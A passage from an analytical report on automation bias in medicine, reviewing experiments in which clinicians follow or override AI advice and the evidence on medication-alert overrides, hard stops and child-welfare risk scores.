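In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. The physicians treated 89 percent of the "high" patients and 56 percent of the "low" ones. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Their rating for the "low" group was about right, but they still withheld the drug from many of those patients. At these recovery rates, treating "low" patients as often as "high" ones would have led to about five more recoveries among each physician's 30 "low" patients.

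The drug in the second experiment had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "high" patients and 37 percent of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, though the correct rating was zero for both. In each experiment the two ratings differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect in psychology.

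The physicians had enough information to doubt the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, and about 70 percent of each group recovered. But judging how well a drug works also requires seeing how untreated patients do, and the typical physician left only three "high" patients untreated. By following the label, physicians missed some of the evidence against it. A nurse who gives fluids after every sepsis alert has the same problem, because she never sees how those patients would have done without them.

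In the first experiment, neither a physician's general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug, so a hospital can't assume that staff who are sceptical of AI will catch its mistakes.

It's less clear that the physicians erred because the labels were presented as AI. No group of physicians saw the same labels attributed to a human colleague, and Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in internet volunteers without presenting the labels as AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that did make that comparison, in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether or not the researchers attributed it to an AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who know nothing about a disease may sensibly follow a classification they assume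 somebody has validated. That explains the treatment choices better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 results.

### Wrong advice about one patient

Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, had to recognise a mistake in a single case, without a series of past results to learn from. Most experiments test this skill.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 259 clinicians in nine US states cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. A machine-learning model scored the likelihood of each condition. In a set of cases where the model's predictions were nearly all wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the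 time without the model's scores and 50 percent of the time with them.

Training physicians to question a language model didn't solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included judging its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

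The physicians who got only sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the errors scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases, so the difference on the flawed ones was probably larger than this average. Because the trial had no group working without AI, some of the difference may come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The respiratory study avoids this ambiguity because it compares wrong advice with no advice.

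Wrong advice from an AI tool can mislead clinicians even when the tool helps overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

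In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

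These rates depend heavily on which cases are counted. Physicians in Chanda's study abandoned 23 of their 521 initially correct answers, or about 4 percent, but in most of those 521 cases CORA was also right and gave them no reason to change. In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35 percent. The second figure is the one that matters for judging clinicians as a safeguard, because it covers the cases where they need to resist the AI's error.

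One large study points the other way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with and without AI. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the physicians' expertise. But without the AI, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5 percent of cases. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much when physicians would usually have been wrong anyway, so the result is weak evidence that they resist it.

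### The findings from 2023

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians cases of respiratory failure and deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example by making age alone a reason to diagnose pneumonia. The biased predictions cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent.

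The other study, by Dratsch and colleagues, found a far larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

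The 60-point fall doesn't show how much harm a real tool would do, because no AI produced those suggestions and the fall is again measured against results with correct advice. In later studies, Chanda's physicians and Jabbour's 2025 participants followed mistakes that real models had made, so planted errors can't explain the whole effect. But when clinicians had first recorded their own answer, as in the dermatology study, they kept it more often than not.

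Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when it doesn't come from a persuasive chatbot. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an older study of antidepressant prescribing, clinicians' choices matched experts' choices 35.7 percent of the time without advice and 29.9 percent with incorrect advice. Correct advice didn't improve their choices by a statistically significant amount, so a tool like this could have left patients worse off even if most of its recommendations were correct.

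### Experience, time and confidence

Experience usually helps. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and pathology experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. Xu and colleagues also gave their task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

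That would also explain why experience didn't help the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, who had practised for more than a decade on average. The disease was invented, so their medical knowledge didn't apply. An oncology nurse like Melissa Beebe may be very good at spotting a bad sepsis alert in a leukaemia patient but no better than a novice at judging an unexplained staffing score.

The clinicians AI helps most may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language-model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives a tool only to junior staff, who have the most to learn from it, is relying on the people least able to correct its mistakes.

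The experts in Rosbach's study assessed half of the images under time pressure. They didn't abandon correct judgements more often on those images, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Earlier experiments outside medicine gave conflicting results on whether people rely on automation more or less when hurried.

Researchers often measure this kind of leaning as the "weight of advice":

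weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it completely. People typically move about 30 percent of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved 54 percent. Rosbach's team used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but it becomes a problem when experts give a bad AI estimate the same weight as a good one.

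Experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, possibly because people feel surer when a second opinion matches their own. An insurer or hospital that asks reviewers how confident they are in a decision should therefore ask before the reviewers see the AI's output.

### Seeing the advice first

Someone who sees an AI's answer first may look for signs that it is right, or may not move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Xu's team tested the effect by randomly assigning participants to diagnose each photograph before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its answer first did worse. Among physicians who also received a written explanation from a language model, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share classed as fully deferential by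 19 percentage points.

The researchers labelled physicians deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. With unaided accuracy of 11.5 percent, a physician who ignored the AI would miss two cases in a row about 78 percent of the time, and so could be labelled deferential just for not knowing the answers. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly between the two groups, so the increase is still informative, but the share labelled deferential isn't a reliable measure of how many physicians deferred to the AI.

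By the end of the task, when everyone had received the same information, the two groups were about equally accurate. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, likewise found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. If a tool is usually right, showing its answer first may do little harm on average, but the harm falls on the patients it is wrong about.

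### Whether explanations help

Experiments give little support to the hope that clinicians will notice bad reasoning if they can see why a model reached its answer. The FDA's test for decision software rests partly on this hope. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical research and concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

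In the 2023 study of respiratory failure, some clinicians saw X-rays with highlighting that showed which areas the model had used. The highlighting exposed the flaw, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For example, it showed that a model biased by age had used low bone density, which doesn't help diagnose pneumonia. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the highlighting, compared with 11.3 points among those who didn't, and the difference could be due to chance.

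Written explanations are easier to follow, which may be why their results vary more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The errors in that output were ones GPT-4 had made itself.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
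|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer's team concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with almost none, so it doesn't seem to have helped them reject bad advice. Part of the radiologists' improvement came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage disappeared in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

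The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. A list that already contains the alternatives may make a doctor feel that someone has already considered them.

Citations can make a wrong answer look well supported. In the dermatology study, physicians judged whether each source backed CORA's answer. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small. The physicians also weren't randomly assigned supportive citations, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source generously. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong also adopted its answer more often if they saw support (76.9 percent) than if they didn't (34 percent).

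It isn't clear that clinicians do better without explanations. In Xu's study, clinicians performed best with a prediction alone, as MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports, but their advantage over colleagues who saw language-model explanations could have been due to chance. The explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, whose accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 percent with highlighting added. The extra gain from highlighting wasn't statistically significant.

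To contest a denial, patients and their doctors still need to know the insurer's reasons for it.

### What reduces the effect

Making clinicians record a judgement before they see the output takes little effort, and Xu's results favour it. But it is only a partial remedy. The physicians in Chanda's study had all recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. It also suits some jobs better than others. A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse who may not have been thinking about sepsis. An insurer's reviewer already has a file to assess by a deadline, so the software could easily hide the predicted 14-day stay until the reviewer had read the therapy notes and entered their own estimate.

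Another approach is for the software to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In their 2025 study, Jabbour and colleagues hid the doubtful predictions from 134 of the clinicians and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in practice. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which ones were wrong.

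Warnings about particular answers look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a second trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

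The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. If the lights produced most of the benefit, the physicians were better protected because other software had found the errors for them, and they would lose that protection whenever all the models made the same mistake. Still, a nurse or reviewer who is prompted to recheck the right case is better off than one who must stay suspicious of everything. General warnings also have some support. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians, warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias the students absorbed.

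### From written cases to wards

The participants read cases on a screen, so they couldn't examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for the next blood test, all of which would help on a ward. But they also had only one task, and nobody would be harmed by a wrong answer or annoyed by an override. In real hospitals, workload and fear of discipline could make clinicians less likely to act on a doubt. An experiment can't show whether these differences cancel out.

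The researchers also included unusually many errors, in half of the recommendations in Qazi's trials, half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's 2025 study and 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious. Staff may stop checking a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases, and the single error could be harder to catch. Where false alarms are common, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, staff are more likely to dismiss a true alert than to obey a false one. These experiments barely cover dismissed true alerts.

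Some researchers have tested clinicians in simulated care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a physical simulation in which clinicians received safe and unsafe dose recommendations from an AI. In one part of the experiment, someone working with the researchers played the bedside nurse and challenged the clinicians' decisions. This is closer to how Hart's patient avoided the fluids than anything in an online survey. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to a simulated patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

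Another serious gap is that nearly all of these experiments tested doctors, though nurses face most of the disputed alerts and acuity scores. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* recruited mainly nurses, but it was a pilot with fictional cases drafted by ChatGPT. None of the experiments tested insurers' reviewers making coverage decisions.

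### An experiment that would settle it

A hospital could study the errors its tool already makes, since it can't plant dangerous advice in live care. The software would run for every patient, but staff would not see its output for a randomly chosen half. Specialists who saw neither the output nor the staff's decision would then determine the right answer from the full record. Researchers would compare how often staff decided correctly with and without the output in cases where the tool was wrong. They would make the same comparison in cases where it was right, because hiding good advice could also harm patients. Hiding the output would be easiest to defend for a tool that nobody has yet shown to help patients.

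The study would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 60 to 50 percent. If the tool erred in one case in ten, that would mean nearly 8,000 patients in total, and more to account for the same clinicians deciding many of the cases. The researchers would also need to include nurses and vary whether staff recorded a judgement before seeing the output.

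The experiment would be much cheaper to run in insurance, because reviewers work from files. Independent physicians would first agree on how many days of care each patient in a set of closed cases had needed. An insurer, or a regulator with access to its systems, could then slip those cases into the reviewers' ordinary queue without affecting any patient's coverage. Some reviewers would see a correct prediction, some a prediction that was a week too short, and some no prediction.

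## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

Clinicians who catch some of a tool's mistakes usually reject some of its correct outputs too, so overriding helps patients only if the mistakes it corrects outweigh the ones it introduces. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient for sepsis, simple arithmetic shows when they do.

### The break-even point

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that clinicians override, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they override. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong output makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if:

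e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 10 percent of them wrong, which makes 100 errors. Clinicians override 60 percent of these, leaving 40. If they also override 5 percent of the 900 correct outputs, they add 45 new errors, for a total of 85. If they override 10 percent, they add 90, for a total of 130, and patients would have been better off if clinicians had always followed the tool. The break-even value of *f*, the share of correct outputs that clinicians override, is about 6.7 percent (60 ÷ 900).

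The more accurate the tool, the fewer mistaken overrides it takes to make decisions worse overall. If the error rate falls to 2 percent and clinicians still catch 60 percent of the errors, the break-even value drops to about 1.2 percent (12 ÷ 980).

| Tool's error rate | Share of correct outputs that clinicians override | Errors if everyone follows the tool | Errors after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
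| 10% | 5% | 100 | 85 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 130 |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 18 |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 57 |

Clinicians who override 5 percent of correct outputs reduce errors with the weaker tool but nearly triple them with the better one. When a hospital upgrades its software, override habits learned on the old version will therefore probably add some errors. The real effect could be smaller or larger, because clinicians may not catch the same share of the new tool's errors.

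In other words, overriding reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table's top row, 60 of 105 overrides are right, which is more than half. In the row below it, 60 of 150 are right, which is less than half. A hospital can estimate the share of overrides that are right by reviewing a sample of them, even if it doesn't know how accurate the tool is.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If letting a wrong output stand is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the break-even value for the weaker tool rises from 6.7 to about 33 percent, and clinicians can override freely. If rejecting a correct output is five times as harmful, the break-even value falls to about 1.3 percent.

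Whether it is worse to wrongly override the AI or to wrongly follow it can change from one output to the next. When a sepsis alert fires, wrongly dismissing it is usually the worse mistake. When the same tool rates a patient as low risk, trusting a wrong rating is dangerous, while an unnecessary blood test does little harm. Hospitals should want staff to be more reluctant to dismiss alarms than to override low-risk ratings, which a single target for the override rate can't achieve.

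### Medication alerts

Most of the evidence from real wards concerns medication alerts, which typically apply fixed rules to warn a prescriber about an allergy, a risky combination of drugs or a dose too high for weak kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The researchers in those studies, often pharmacists or physicians reading patients' charts, judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

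| Type of alert | Share of alerts that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Combination of drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts were right in every study that checked them. Overrides of alerts about older patients appear to be right much less often. In the study with the lowest figure, 14.3 percent were right, but prescribers overrode only about 2 percent of the alerts. When an alert is so good that doctors nearly always follow it, the few overrides are likely to be mistakes, and they affect few patients.

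The range for drug combinations, from 0 to 95 percent, is too wide to reflect only how careful the doctors were. Each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, and each hospital had its own alerts. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, but two teams might still have judged the same override differently.

It is also unclear whether some overrides are safe. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1 percent). These doctors kept the order but said they would take a precaution. Whether the override was safe depends on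 whether they did so, and the reason they picked from the menu doesn't show that.

Few studies report all three numbers the formula needs. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. It covers 382 fixed-rule alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used the patients' records to judge whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were appropriate.

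| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Reviewers could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

If an irrelevant alert counts as an error, *e* was 92.7 percent (354 of 382). Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, so *h* was 96 percent. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones, so *f* was 54 percent. An *f* that high would be very harmful with an accurate tool. Here, the doctors made 23 clear mistakes, but they would have made 354 if they had obeyed every alert.

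The alerts did little to reduce mistakes, however. Doctors who ignored every alert would have made 28 mistakes, about as many as these doctors made. The tool was probably better overall than this sample suggests, because Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on the alerts, and less on the responses.

The hospital's logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but the chart review found that doctors had in effect overridden at least 155 of those 182, often by ordering the same drug again within 48 hours.

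A high override rate may mainly reflect the software. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that a commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides than an older one. Researchers usually count overrides without judging whether they were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported this. A hospital that tries to reduce a 90 percent override rate without knowing how many of the overrides were appropriate may be pressing its doctors to obey bad alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend tracking how often staff respond appropriately, and treating a large and lasting fall as the sign of alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because they see too many.

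### What happens to patients after an override

Patient outcomes matter more than a reviewer's opinion of an override. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified only seven adverse drug events, which were more likely when the doctor had overridden the alert in error.

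Wong and colleagues found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of alerts about contraindicated combinations, meaning drugs that doctors should not normally give together. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with no events in only 43 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7 percent.

Bad overrides lead to more injuries than good ones, as expected, but that doesn't show whether the power to override helps patients. To learn that, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors can override with similar patients whose doctors can't. Few studies do this. Research from 2025 and 2026 that follows real overrides through to patients' outcomes is scarce, especially for machine-learning tools.

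The evidence on the alerts themselves is better. In *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reviewed 33 articles, most of them systematic reviews. It found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with medication alerts reduces prescribing and other medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Alerts can evidently help even where doctors override most of them. But AHRQ found the net benefit hard to estimate because different studies, in different settings, measured the benefits and the harms.

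### A trial that nearly removed the override

One randomised trial, published by Brian Strom and colleagues in 2010, varied how easily doctors could override an alert. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already telephoned anyone who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians continued to prescribe the combination.

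In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all doctors in training, to two groups. The control group continued to get telephone calls. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order, with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The pop-up followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning.

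The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it in two ways. They could telephone the pharmacist, who could process the order, or they could enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second option for only seven alerts.

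The block changed what clinicians prescribed. It fired 194 times, and in 57 percent of cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, where 148 orders would have triggered the alert, the figure was 13.5 percent. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

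The ethics committee had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert, and it approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for problems every month. They found four problems in the group with the block. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Penn Medicine said none of the four was harmed, but the committee considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early.

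Roughly one in 13 of the 52 patients for whom the alert fired had a delay. It isn't known whether the block prevented enough injuries to justify these delays, because the researchers didn't examine the records of patients who received both drugs to learn how many of them bled.

The trial also counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on a drug, even if the patient needed it. If these doctors behaved like those in Seoul, some of them reordered the drug hours later, after the ten-minute window had closed.

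In the formula, a hard stop lowers *f* by preventing mistaken overrides, but it also lowers *h* by discouraging correct ones. The delays occurred even though a telephone call would have released the order, so giving doctors a way round a block is not enough if they don't use it when a patient needs the drug.

Later reviews have been cautious about hard stops without rejecting them. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) describes them as increasingly common but potentially problematic. Poly and colleagues think hard stops could reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals introduce them judiciously.

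*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the user. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes found a benefit. The review singles out two studies for harm, the warfarin trial and one that reported a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Both alerts discouraged a treatment that some patients may have needed. Before a hospital blocks an order completely, it should consider what would happen to a patient who had to wait three days for it.

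### Doctors, AI and the two together

Overriding a tool is the extreme case of weighing its output against one's own opinion, which doctors do more often. If doctors did this well, a doctor with AI would outperform either a doctor or the AI alone.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a machine-learning model's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

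The model, which used only the X-ray, matched the reference answers better than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Yet showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the patient's clinical history brought their estimates about 4 percent closer to the reference answers. The history gave radiologists useful information that the model lacked, but they couldn't combine it effectively with the model's predictions.

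The clinicians took the AI into account, moving their estimates about 18 percent closer to its predictions. The resulting gains and losses cancelled out. The shift helped when the model predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, or when the clinicians were unsure themselves. It hurt when the model's prediction was uncertain, or when the clinicians had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

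To explain the losses, the researchers modelled how a radiologist's opinion changes on seeing the AI's prediction. They measured opinions as odds, on a logarithmic scale so that separate pieces of evidence can be added together:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

An ideal reasoner would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

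Counting the same evidence twice can make a doctor too confident. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI's evidence also favours disease by 3 to 1. If the radiologist treats the two as independent, she will multiply them and get 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the AI's evidence comes entirely from the same shadow, the probability is still 75 percent.

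Radiologists may also override an AI's recommendation while accepting its probability estimate. In the researchers' model, a doctor recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm will recommend follow-up at any probability above 10 percent, while one who considers them equally bad will do so only above 50 percent. If the AI estimates a 30 percent chance of disease, the first doctor will recommend follow-up and the second will not. A hospital that reviews overrides should find out whether its staff doubt the software's estimates or differ on how much risk to accept.

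Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given these habits, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Radiologists would then be unable to override the AI in the cases it handled alone. They also found that pairing the two would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

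Even an ideal combination of human and AI would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, scoring 0.88 rather than 0.85. The score measures how reliably a reader ranks patients who have a condition above those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that could not use a patient's history. A newer system that could use it would leave radiologists with less to add. Because the reference answers were expert opinion, a radiologist who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong about the patient.

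Other recent studies, including the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, found that AI advice helps. The language model in that study could look up facts the physicians didn't have, whereas the X-ray model mostly gave radiologists a second reading of an image they already had. But if doctors do better with AI advice than without it, that doesn't show that overrides are useful, because the AI might have done better still on its own. Studies of AI advice should always report how the AI performs alone, as well as how doctors perform with and without it.

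### Call screeners and faulty scores

Some of the most encouraging evidence about overrides in real work comes from outside health care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Its results may not carry over to nurses or doctors.

In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical model that used families' records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. A technical fault then made the software read some records as zeros, so some families received the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and used them to examine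 decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58 percent of the calls that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. They also seemed to recognise many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest.

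The social workers who visited these families provide a partial check on whether the screeners were right. They accepted more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. Nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners closed, so the study can't show how many children they missed.

Screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. They were noticeably more sceptical of these only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those the fault had wrongly labelled. So they overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels, but also up to 34 percent of the correct ones. If they overrode close to 34 percent of the correct labels, overriding would not have reduced errors unless more than four in ten mandatory labels were wrong.

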